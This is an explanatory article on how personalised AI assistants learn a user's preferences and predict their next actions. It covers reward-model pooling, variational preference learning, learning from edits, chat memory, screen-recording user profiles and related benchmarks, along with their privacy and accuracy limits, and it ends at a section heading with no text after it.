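# AI assistants that learn a user's preferences and predict their next actions: how they work, and the risks to privacy and autonomy

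## What personalised assistants are and what they record

A personalised AI assistant is a program that adapts its behaviour to one user, using what it has recorded about them. The record may contain only a few settings, or it may include years of conversation, an email account, or everything that appears on a screen. Current assistants run on a language model, which is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. In 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Google each released an assistant that keeps working between conversations and makes suggestions without being asked.

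These systems draw on two lines of research. Preference learning uses a person's choices, ratings, edits or other behaviour to estimate what they want. Next action prediction forecasts what a particular user will do next from a record of their recent and earlier actions.

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, give an example of predicting a user's next actions. A researcher gets a notification, checks their email and reads the reviews of a paper they have submitted. From this sequence and the researcher's past habits, a good predictor should predict that they will look through the outstanding experiments in their experiment-tracking log, then message their coauthors on Slack, a workplace chat service, to divide up the revisions. The example comes from the first author's own user model, which is a system's stored or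 learned representation of one person. The prediction depends on how this researcher has handled reviews in the past, because the reviews themselves don't mention Slack or these coauthors. Another person with the same reviews might go for a walk instead.

### Reactive and proactive assistants

An ordinary chatbot is reactive: it replies to a user's request, then does nothing until the next one. A proactive assistant offers help or acts without being asked. For the researcher, it might open the experiment log, or draft the message to the coauthors and hold it for approval.

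The line between following instructions and taking initiative is not sharp. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Gemini Spark, which can check a user's credit card statements every month and flag new subscription fees. The user asks once and the check then recurs, so this is closer to a standing order than an initiative. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example that involves more initiative. One of OpenAI's assistants, called Dots, notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago, but never mentioned to it, now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

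The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, argues that this kind of initiative will make the current products last. People come to an assistant with one idea to try, then don't know what else to ask for. Suggestions give them other things to try. Siegler also expects users to switch off a service that interrupts too much or makes suggestions that feel "creepy".

Proactivity also changes what the assistant has to record. A reactive assistant can ask the user, who is already present, for any information it lacks, but a proactive one needs that information before the user makes a request, so it has to continuously monitor some source of information about the user. Siegler describes services that monitor the inbox, calendar and to-do list to work out what to raise.

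### Where knowledge of a user can sit

Personalisation means changing an assistant's behaviour to fit one user. Developers can do this by adjusting the model's weights or its prompt, or by storing a memory that the software searches.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions, that determine its output for a given input. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which could be the record of one person. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that estimates how much a person would prefer each output. Scores are easier to get in next action prediction, because the system can wait and compare its prediction with what the user did.

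Storing facts about a user in a model's weights has drawbacks. Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier findings that patterns learned in the weights often fail to carry over to new situations, even when the model readily uses the same information in its prompt. Changing the weights also takes far more data than adding a line to the prompt, which is a problem when a person's habits change from month to month. Users also cannot read what is stored in the weights.

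The prompt is everything the model receives as input for one reply: the user's request, plus any text the surrounding software adds. Adding information to the prompt is the simplest way to personalise an assistant. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, the journalist Mithun MK describes plain text files, with names like soul.md or agents.md, in which users of such assistants specify how the program should behave and what it must not do without asking. A person can read such a file and change it in a minute. However, a model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a month of somebody's computer use will not fit. Shaikh and colleagues add that including everything brings in noise, which can make the output worse.

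A searchable memory avoids the limit by keeping the record outside the model. When the assistant needs information, the software searches the record and copies the best matches into the prompt, which is called retrieval. In Shaikh and colleagues' system, the model first writes out its reasoning about what the user is doing, then uses that text to search its past observations and inferences before predicting what the user will do next. If the user receives difficult reviews, the model might retrieve an earlier note that this user divides such work among coauthors.

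OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how memory has developed in ChatGPT, a commercial assistant. In April 2024 the company launched saved memories, which the model wrote only during a conversation and usually only after a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. These memories became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats to write and update memories without being asked. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so a note about a trip to Singapore planned for July becomes a note about a past trip. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories.

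In practice, the three places (the memory, the prompt and the weights) overlap. A memory affects a reply only when part of it reaches the prompt, and the weights determine what the model then does with it. Shaikh and colleagues use all three by training a model's weights to search a memory well. OpenAI's description of its memories as context for later conversations involves no separate weights for each user.

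### What assistants record

The sources of data differ mostly in how much of a person's life they cover. Stated settings, such as an instruction about tone, a dietary restriction or a topic to avoid, are among the narrowest, as are ratings. Users of Google's Daily Brief, a morning summary of mail and appointments, can steer it with a thumbs up or down. Such data is short and users know it is there, but it covers only what they thought to state and stays the same until somebody changes it. For the researcher with the reviews, a setting could fix the tone of the message to the coauthors, but the assistant could not learn from it that the message should go out today.

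Assistants also record what people mention in passing during chats. OpenAI counts "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, because it implies that restaurant suggestions should be local. In one of its demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and the reply draws on earlier conversations about wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning and a dislike of cramped solo seating. Chats can also provide implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference from behaviour, such as dismissing a suggestion, rather than from a stated rating.

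Shaikh and colleagues, who are arguing for their own approach, complain that a model which sees only prompts and memories of prompts looks at the user "through a narrow keyhole", with no view of what led up to the request. The Singapore demonstration suggests that prompts and memories can still reveal a fair amount. But the complaint holds for the opening example, because the chats contain nothing to act on unless the researcher tells the chatbot that reviews have arrived.

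Connected accounts fill some of that gap. Email, calendars, files and bank accounts contain dated events that the user never described to the assistant, and other people's words as well as the user's own. According to OpenAI's help pages, when Memory is on, eligible information from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account may help personalise ChatGPT. Since 29 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a change in a supported connected app has also been able to start an automated task. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Meta's assistant look through an inbox. It found an important message that Ulanoff had missed, drafted a reply for the two of them to edit, and sent it. With such access, an assistant could detect when the researcher's reviews arrived, but it would still have no record of the experiment log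 unless that was also connected.

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an optional feature called browser memories that keeps facts and insights from a user's browsing but not the full content of pages.

Continuous screen recording has the widest reach. It covers every application, including those that offer the assistant no connection, and it preserves the order of events. It also captures material that nobody chose to share, such as a colleague's message open in another window. Raw images are of little use for forecasting until they are turned into descriptions by a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Shaikh and colleagues' recorder, NAPsack, takes screenshots continuously, keeps those from just before and after each burst of clicking, scrolling or typing, and passes them in batches to a vision-language model, which returns captions such as "Clicked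 the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar."

Recording clicks and keystrokes alongside screenshots improved automatic captions of a user's activity in a test by Shaikh and colleagues. One of the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions of their own computer use, and two wrote 354 descriptions of what happened in them. A language model then rated how closely the automatic captions matched the human ones, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Captions from screenshots alone, with idle frames removed, scored 0.60, and adding mouse and keyboard events raised the score to 0.70. When two researchers compared the captions, the version with input events won 85.8% of its comparisons, against 49.6% for the version without. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the gain to short, keyboard-heavy actions, such as typing a single command or switching between windows, which a sequence of images can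 easily miss. Removing idle frames cut storage from 295 to 76 megabytes with no loss of quality.

Half an hour of one person's computer use is a small sample, and the people who judged the captions had also built the tool. The gap in the human comparison is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test measured how well the captions describe what a person did, which is easier than predicting what they will do next.

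### The market in December 2026

The best-known proactive assistants read users' accounts. Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, initially for the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and users choose which apps it can access. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises unprompted suggestions based on details that a person may have mentioned only once, such as turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,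 said about 25% of those who had created a Muse used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million people.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for adults on its more expensive plans. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and works through the apps that its user connects. Since late October, some American subscribers have also received unprompted text messages from their Dots. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers worldwide on the $20-a-month Plus plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*) and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Google had announced Gemini Spark earlier, on 19 May 2026 (Gizmodo, 2026), and tied it closely to Gmail, Docs and its other office tools. In late July Google opened Spark to its middle subscription tier in the US and to its top tier elsewhere, but the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland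 and Nigeria remained excluded (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). By 2 August Spark was available in 160 countries (Belfiore, 2026, *Gemini Spark*). Google cited 900 million monthly users in May, but that figure covers the whole Gemini app and gives little indication of how many people use Spark. Smaller rivals include the startup Instinct and the open-source agent OpenClaw, which people can run on their own hardware.

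Another group of tools watches the screen. It includes NAPsack, research software that anyone can install, and commercial products such as Microsoft's Recall and OpenAI's Chronicle. In May, Google announced a dictation feature for Mac computers that also uses what is on the screen to turn loose speech into a finished draft, but its description doesn't mention continuous recording. The launch announcements for Muse and Spark don't describe a model trained to forecast an individual's next actions. The closest feature in OpenAI's release notes is in its coding tool, Codex, which since 9 October has suggested to some subscribers the next message they might type, based only on the current conversation.

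## Learning one person's preferences from choices, edits and conversations

Developers usually train an assistant on the preferences of many other people before it learns anything about a particular user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show raters two answers to the same request, record which one each rater prefers, fit a reward model to these choices, and use the model's scores to train the assistant. This method treats all the raters' choices as evidence of a single set of preferences. Most methods for learning one person's preferences try to correct this.

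### How pooling loses the individual

The link between choices and scores comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It gives a 50% probability of choosing A when the rewards are equal, about 88% when A's reward is higher by 2, and about 12% when it is lower by 2. The difference is also the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

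A reward model is usually a neural network that reads a request and an answer and outputs r. Developers train it on a large set of comparisons. For each one, the formula turns the model's two scores into the probability of the rater's choice, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The calculation ignores who made each choice. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that choices only give information about differences between rewards, so rewards of 100 and 50 produce the same probability as rewards of 50 and 0.

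Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The log-odds of choosing the short answer are +2 in the first group and −2 in the second, so the first group picks it 88% of the time and the second 12%. In the pooled data, short answers win 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58%, of comparisons, so the best-fitting difference in reward is 0.31. That difference would fit a user with only a slight preference for short answers, but every user in the example has a strong preference for one or the other.

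Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it pushes the assistant towards whichever answer scores higher, even if only by 0.31. The assistant would tend to give everyone short answers, including the 40% who would choose the long one about seven times out of eight. In simulations by Poddar and colleagues, the fitted rewards also followed the majority when one group outnumbered another.

Now suppose the system knows that the two groups exist and keeps track of who chose what. A new user, who has a 40% chance of belonging to the long-answer group, picks a long answer. Members of that group do this 88% of the time and other users 12%, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of membership by about 7.4. Odds of 40 to 60 become 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83%. A second long answer raises the odds to 36 to 1, or 97%. The chance that this user's next choice will be a long answer rises from 42%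 at the start to 75% after one such choice and 86% after two.

Two clicks can therefore be enough to classify someone. These groups differ in the length of answers they prefer, but the calculation would work the same way for groups that differed in politics or health, if their choices were as distinctive. Weaker evidence requires many more observations. If one group were only 1.1 times as likely as the other to skip a certain kind of post, the system would need 42 skips to reach 97%, even if every skip were independent of the rest.

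### A hidden variable for each user

Real users don't fall into two groups of known size, so Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, replaces the groups with a latent variable z. This is a short list of numbers, not directly observed, that represents whatever makes one person's choices differ from another's. The reward becomes r(answer, z), so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another.

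Two networks learn together. An encoder reads several comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over z, written q(z). A value drawn from that distribution goes into the reward model, which predicts how the same person chose between another pair of answers. Training maximises the average of:

log P(the person's choice, given z) − KL(q(z), p(z))

The log-probability rises when the predictions are accurate. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(z) is from a fixed starting distribution p(z). Penalizing it discourages the encoder from moving q(z) far from p(z) on little evidence.

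The training data must contain several comparisons from each person, grouped by person, but it needs no personal facts such as age or nationality. A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and the encoder estimates their z from the answers. The system can also pick the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

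To test the method on language models, Poddar and colleagues built artificial users from a dataset that scores answers on several qualities. One user always preferred the more helpful answer, and another the more honest one. On pairs where the two disagreed, an ordinary pooled reward model built on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, predicted 47% of choices, no better than chance. Variational preference learning predicted 76%. With four artificial users and a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 61%. The method still did better than the pooled model when a quarter of the survey answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information, and the method did about as well as the pooled model.

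Artificial users who always follow one rule are much easier to tell apart than people. The method also depends on who was in the training data. If all the training users agreed about something, the encoder cannot learn that a new user might disagree. The training users therefore have to differ in the ways that matter for a new person's recommendations, a requirement that *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyzes mathematically.

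*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It uses 2,830 questions, each with the asker's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for that person should cover. A language model wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them, and a reward model had to score the first one higher. Variational preference learning was right 58% to 67% of the time, depending on the subject area, against 58% to 61% for a pooled model trained on the same data. However, this is not a fair test of the method, because each person in the dataset asks only one question and Ma and colleagues had to adapt the method to work without the set of comparisons it relies on.

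The best score in that benchmark, 76%, came from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that was given no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such scores to overlap between what individuals want and what most people want. Their human ratings fit this explanation, because raters also gave the answers written for the user higher scores for helpfulness (about 4.9 out of 5, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the others). Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, which may have raised its score. A good part of the 76% therefore probably doesn't depend on knowing the user.

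Adding the person's raw history to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of what the person would probably want from an answer. With that list in the prompt, the reward models regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it.

### Past text and written profiles

Other methods also condense a person's history but leave the model's weights alone. One is retrieval from what the user has written before. Another is a written profile, which replaces the retrieved pieces with a summary in plain language. Either one needs a stock of the user's own text, which an email or social media account can supply. (Some newer systems write the profile from screenshots.)

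Researchers have compared many of these methods on the LaMP (Language Model Personalization) benchmark. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) describes its tasks, which include deciding which of two papers a researcher is more likely to cite, predicting how many stars a customer will give a product, and writing a headline or tweet in a particular person's style. The average user history ranges from about 16 tweets in one task to more than 180 reviews in another.

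Early gains were modest. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the component that searches the user's history, and improved on the best earlier results by 5.5% on average. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) combined a summary with retrieved text, but the small model it used could fit only one retrieved item alongside the summary. Current models can fit far more, but *Less Is Personal* (2026) still looks for the smallest sufficient profile, which makes sense if, as Ma and colleagues found, extra history can do harm.

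The LaMP benchmark splits its data in two ways, according to *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025). One split tests a method on people who were absent from training, and the other tests it on the later behaviour of people who were included. But even the people absent from training have a history the method can use. When a user has written nothing, there is nothing to retrieve, so the assistant falls back on its general behaviour.

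The target is also a problem, because LaMP treats what the person did as the right answer and scores generated text by the words it shares with what they wrote. A method would score well for giving a journalist more headlines like their old ones, even if the journalist was trying to move away from them.

### Learning from edits

A system can learn more from an edit than from a choice, because an edit shows what the user wanted instead. People also edit drafts for their own purposes, so nobody has to answer a survey. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a writing assistant called CIPHER in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*.

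CIPHER drafts a summary or an email, which the user edits. A language model compares the two versions and writes a short description of a preference that would explain the changes, such as a liking for bullet points. CIPHER stores this description with a numerical representation of the task. For each new task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks, up to five, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then changes very little, CIPHER keeps the merged description.

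For a new user, the description is blank and the first draft is generic. After that, every edit can help with similar tasks. In the main experiment, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, simulated a user who wanted different things from different documents, such as bullet points from a Wikipedia page and playful storytelling from a news article. Over 200 tasks of each type, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Limiting each edit's influence to similar tasks was important, since a version that applied one general description, drawn from all past edits, to every document led to 20% more editing of summaries than no learning.

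Gao and colleagues also ran a small check in which three people left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of drafts from a system that had the correct preference. But these people were applying a preference the researchers had given them, so the check doesn't show that CIPHER can learn a person's own preferences.

Results were much weaker with real people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026). Participants adapted ten machine-written summaries for either children or busy managers. The system used simplified versions of the edit-based methods that did not search for similar documents. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 34 who had rushed or had left the first summary unchanged. Among those whose past edits went into the prompt as examples, the last summary needed about as much editing as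 the first.

A version that kept a written list of preferences did improve in a group of eight people. But all eight appeared to have only deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou saw signs of fatigue. The system correctly inferred that a user had shortened a summary, but its note didn't include the original or final length, and later summaries were no shorter.

Gröner and Chiou also discuss anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. A person given a draft may edit it only until it is acceptable, not until it matches what they would have written themselves. The assistant's draft then influences the edits it learns from.

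This study was small, used an older model, GPT-4o, and assigned each participant an audience, so it can't show that learning from edits fails in general. Its results still make the 73% saving a poor guide to what real users would get. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) goes further than CIPHER by training the model's weights on edits from a deployed assistant's logs, for either one user or many. However, it still tests personalisation on simulated users.

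### Chat memory

Ordinary conversation supplies more evidence of a person's preferences than choices or edits do, but the evidence is less direct because people mostly use chatbots to get things done. A user might ask for help with an email that happens to mention where they like to eat. A memory system like ChatGPT's has to pick out such details and decide which to keep.

In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version. The software cuts the conversation history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model reads the first chunk and writes a memory. It then reads each further chunk together with the existing memory and writes a replacement of at most 2,048 tokens. At the end, it must answer a question using only the memory. When the answer suits the user, reinforcement learning makes the whole sequence of memories more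 likely, so the model learns to choose what to keep before it sees the question.

On Jiang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, a small model trained this way got 55% of answers right. The same model got 54% when trained to read the full 32,000-token history, so condensing the history to a sixteenth of its length did not measurably reduce accuracy.

Chat memory needs no ratings or surveys, but it starts empty, so a new user's first conversations are generic. The system also has to guess what a remark reveals. The reply "make it shorter" probably shows a preference, while "now translate it" is probably just the next task. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method that learns from follow-up messages, assumes that users are on average trying to get a response they'll find more satisfying. It allows for exceptions, because the model may misread the feedback, the message may only advance the task, or the user's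 goals may have changed.

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Personalization* that an assistant that learns only from whether the user accepts or rejects its offers may end up making fewer offers and so receiving less feedback. Their desktop assistant also searches its records for moments when the user seemed stuck or kept repeating an operation. They acknowledge that these are only possible openings for help, since the user has not confirmed wanting any.

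### How well current models use what they know

Older benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could find a preference and follow it later. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes PrefEval as 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, with unrelated conversation between the two. PersonaMem-v2 made this harder by leaving most preferences unstated. In December 2025, OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 scored 37% to 48% across the benchmark's 1,000 simulated users, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

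Those models are now out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative. They were right 49% of the time when a user's preference fitted the stereotype for their background, and 33% of the time when it went against the stereotype. Removing irrelevant conversations, which shortened the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, did not significantly improve their accuracy. The models evidently misinterpreted the relevant passages rather than failing to find them.

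Newer models have trouble with a different skill, setting a preference aside when it doesn't apply. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same and only the circumstances change. One simulated user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one situation they have plenty of credit on their wristband, and in the other they have only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

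Lu and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In one, the model chose from four prepared replies. In the other, it wrote its own reply, and a different model judged whether the reply used the preference and suited the situation. The table gives percentages of pairs.

| Model | Chose a suitable reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable reply in both situations | Used the preference in both written replies |
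|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Claude Opus 5 did best at choosing replies and chose correctly in both coffee situations. But when it wrote its own reply for the user who was short of credit, it treated the preference as a rule to satisfy whatever the circumstances, and told them to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

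The scores for written replies are probably somewhat too harsh, because the judge counted even implicit reliance on a preference as use. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which a model covered both possibilities, for example by recommending one thing if the user was alone and another if they had company, although a real user might be happy with that. But the effect is large and depends on the memory. Without the memory, answers from the six models tested matched the preference far less often. A stricter instruction, explaining that a true preference may not apply, raised GPT-6 Astra's success with written replies only from 17.9% to 26.8%.

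These situations were synthetic, but Yang and Liu (2026), in *ProcessPrefBench*, used three months of real conversations between two knowledge workers and AI models. They found 66 cases in which something the person had revealed in one conversation, such as the standard of evidence they expect, should affect a later answer without the person repeating it. They scored how well answers met the preference on a scale from 0 to 2. Supplying the earlier conversation raised the score by 0.20 points, and supplying a distilled instruction raised it by 0.24, but the difference between the two was not reliable. Yang and Liu selected the relevant conversations in advance, so the models didn't have to find them. The study included only two people, so it is better evidence that such learning can work than of how often it does.

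Meta has much more behavioural data. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million social media events to build histories for 200 users. The AI agents tested could do only a limited part of the work, and recommendations and unprompted actions were among the hardest tasks. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws artificial users from each pool. GPT-5.5 then added names, careers and conversations. Because the users are artificial, the benchmark can't establish how well an assistant would understand a real person.

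### What choices leave out

All of these methods infer preferences from behaviour, but behaviour has other causes, including mistakes. In the example with two groups, somebody who likes short answers still picks a long one 12% of the time. If that happens on their first visit, the system becomes 83% confident that they belong to the wrong group. If they then pick a short answer, the two choices cancel out and the estimate returns to where it started.

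A passing mood does more damage, because it affects several choices at once. A person in a hurry may pick five short answers in an afternoon for a single reason, and the simple calculation counts them as five separate pieces of evidence. Skipped posts are especially hard to interpret, since the person may have disliked the post, been distracted, or just been scrolling fast. Skips make up about 64% of the events in PersonaMem-v3, and nothing in its profiles is inferred from a single skip. An explicit event, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit event counts for half. A lasting preference needs a score of 20 if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest needs only 3, but it can expire when the trip, purchase or medical consultation behind it is over. The researchers chose these thresholds by trial on this dataset, so other datasets may need different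 ones.

Preferences can also change permanently. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) provides 2,939 simulated conversations in which a preference shifts between being established, uncertain and revised. Developers can use them to test whether an assistant adjusts when it no longer has good reason to rely on a stored preference. The assistant's own earlier suggestions may cause such a change by altering what the user chooses.

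Shared accounts bring back the problem of pooling. If one member of a couple prefers short answers, the other prefers long ones, and they use the account equally, the log-odds for the account come out at zero. More data will make that estimate more precise, but it still won't describe either person's preference.

People also do things on someone else's behalf. A woman who buys a pram for her sister looks like an expectant mother in her order history. Conversations contain more clues about who something is for, but the models tested in PersonaMem-v2 made poor use of them. They were right about users' own preferences 42% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's. An assistant could ask whom the pram is for, but each question takes some of the user's attention, and learning from behaviour was supposed to save them that effort.

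## Building a written profile from screen activity

A recording of the screen could show who the pram was for, because it would probably include the sister's message asking for it. But that message would be hard to find among thousands of screenshots. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models turn the recordings into a written profile, called a General User Model (GUM). The profile is a list of propositions, each a single inferred statement about the user in plain language, with a score for how confident the system is that it's true. The user can read, edit and delete propositions, and any program with the user's permission can search them.

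Suppose the user opens a message thread in which a friend invites them to a wedding.

### From the screen to a proposition

The software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A vision-language model then transcribes what is on the screen, such as the open windows and their text, and describes what the user did over up to ten frames. In this case the transcript would contain the friend's message. The later stages use a text-only model, so they can't recover anything the transcript leaves out.

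After a privacy filter has checked the transcript, the text model (Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights) writes its reasoning about what the transcript reveals, then a proposition, then a confidence score. It writes the reasoning first because this generally improves a model's output and gives the user some explanation of the inference. One invitation can produce several propositions. For example, the model gives a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user has been invited to a friend's wedding, since the invitation is on the screen, but only 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, since nobody has mentioned one.

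The model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the software rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Shaikh and colleagues prompt it to be conservative, because the user may have only glanced at an open window. Scores of 8 or more require explicit evidence that the user was actively engaged with the material. The researchers could instead have used the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, but these tend to be too high.

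According to General User Models' *Models API Reference*, the software stores each proposition with its reasoning, scores, version number and links to the observations that support it. A user puzzled by the entry about the suit could trace it back to the invitation.

### Finding related propositions

The invitation doesn't show whether the user already owns a suit, but last week's browsing might, so the software compares each new proposition with the ones it already has. It starts with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. Because BM25 matches only words, a search for "suit" could miss an entry about formal wear. Developers can replace it with a search that compares meanings.

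The software then adjusts each result for its age:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−a × 2 × age in days)

Here exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and a is the decay score that the language model assigned to the proposition when writing it. After three days, a proposition with a = 0.1 keeps exp(−0.6), or about 55%, of its relevance, while one with a = 0.6 keeps exp(−3.6), or about 3%.

These figures follow the printed formula, in which a high score means fast decay. The paper's prose instead uses a high score for slow decay, giving 1.0 to the author being a PhD student and 0.6 to the author debugging a memory leak, which is supposed to be temporary. Under the formula, those scores would make the PhD fade faster than the bug. The paper's example of a revision fits the formula better, because its decay score falls as a habit comes to look permanent.

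Even with slow decay, at a = 0.1, relevance halves about every three and a half days and falls to 0.25% of its original value after a month. If the invitation to a June wedding arrived in March, by May it would rank below almost any recent entry that shared a word with the search, unless something had refreshed it. Programs that search the profile can turn the age adjustment off.

To avoid returning several versions of one fact, the software also picks entries one at a time and lowers the score of any that closely resemble one it has already picked. The language model then labels each result as practically identical to the new proposition, similar to it, or unrelated.

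Other programs can use the same search. When the first author typed "help me with this section" into a chatbot, the search supplied propositions about which section of the paper they were writing, what they had recently read and what their advisor had suggested. The chatbot could then draft a relevant paragraph without asking which section they meant.

### Revising the profile

Depending on the label, the software skips the new proposition, adds it, or combines it with an old one. To combine them, the language model takes both propositions, their reasoning, and the observations behind them, then writes a replacement with new scores. In the paper's example, the profile already contains, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, the proposition that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. The user then sends a colleague ice cream recipes during a meeting, and this produces a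 second proposition, also with a confidence of 6. The model combines the two into the proposition that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user and gives it a confidence of 10.

New evidence can also lower confidence. If the user wrote to the friend that they had borrowed a suit, confidence in the entry about needing one should drop, perhaps to zero. The software keeps entries with zero confidence so the user can see them, but by default it leaves them out of search results.

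A language model reads the evidence and writes down the new score without using a formula. In the example of users who preferred short or long answers, Bayes' rule determined how far each choice should move the estimate. If each ice cream observation were an independent 60% indication of the same habit, starting from even odds, Bayes' rule would combine them to about 69%, not 100%. The comparison is loose because the propositions differ slightly in what they claim, but it does mean that the scores can't be taken as probabilities until somebody has checked them against the facts.

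### The email study

Shaikh and colleagues ran that check with 18 people. Each exported the last 200 emails from their Gmail primary inbox, which the software processed in order. Each participant then judged whether 30 propositions about themselves were accurate, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions, and ranked propositions from the different versions against each other. One reduced version could revise propositions but not search for related ones, so it used as many recent propositions as fit in its context window. The other neither searched nor revised, and gave no confidence scores.

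| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| Without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74% | – | 42% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each proposition's confidence score and its truth value (1 if it was accurate, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 contributes a squared difference of 0.01 if the proposition is accurate and 0.81 if it isn't. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 produces a Brier score of 0.25, regardless of which propositions are accurate.

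Accuracy barely differed between the versions, and the differences were not statistically significant. One reason is that true statements are easy to write. For example, one proposition that participants marked as correct was that a person knew investments can lose money. The gain was in calibration, or how well the confidence scores match the share of propositions that are true. Without retrieval, the scores were worse than a constant score of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that related emails are often far apart in an inbox, so the recent propositions seldom include the one that needs revising.

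The full system's Brier score of 0.17 is less impressive than the comparison with 0.36 suggests. About 76% of its propositions were accurate, so giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.18. The confidence scores still carried some information, since participants judged all the propositions with the highest confidence to be accurate. Most of the error came from accurate propositions with low confidence. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence, because an overconfident system may act on preferences the user doesn't have. But a program that ignored every proposition with confidence below 0.5 would discard many accurate ones.

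### Five days of screen recording

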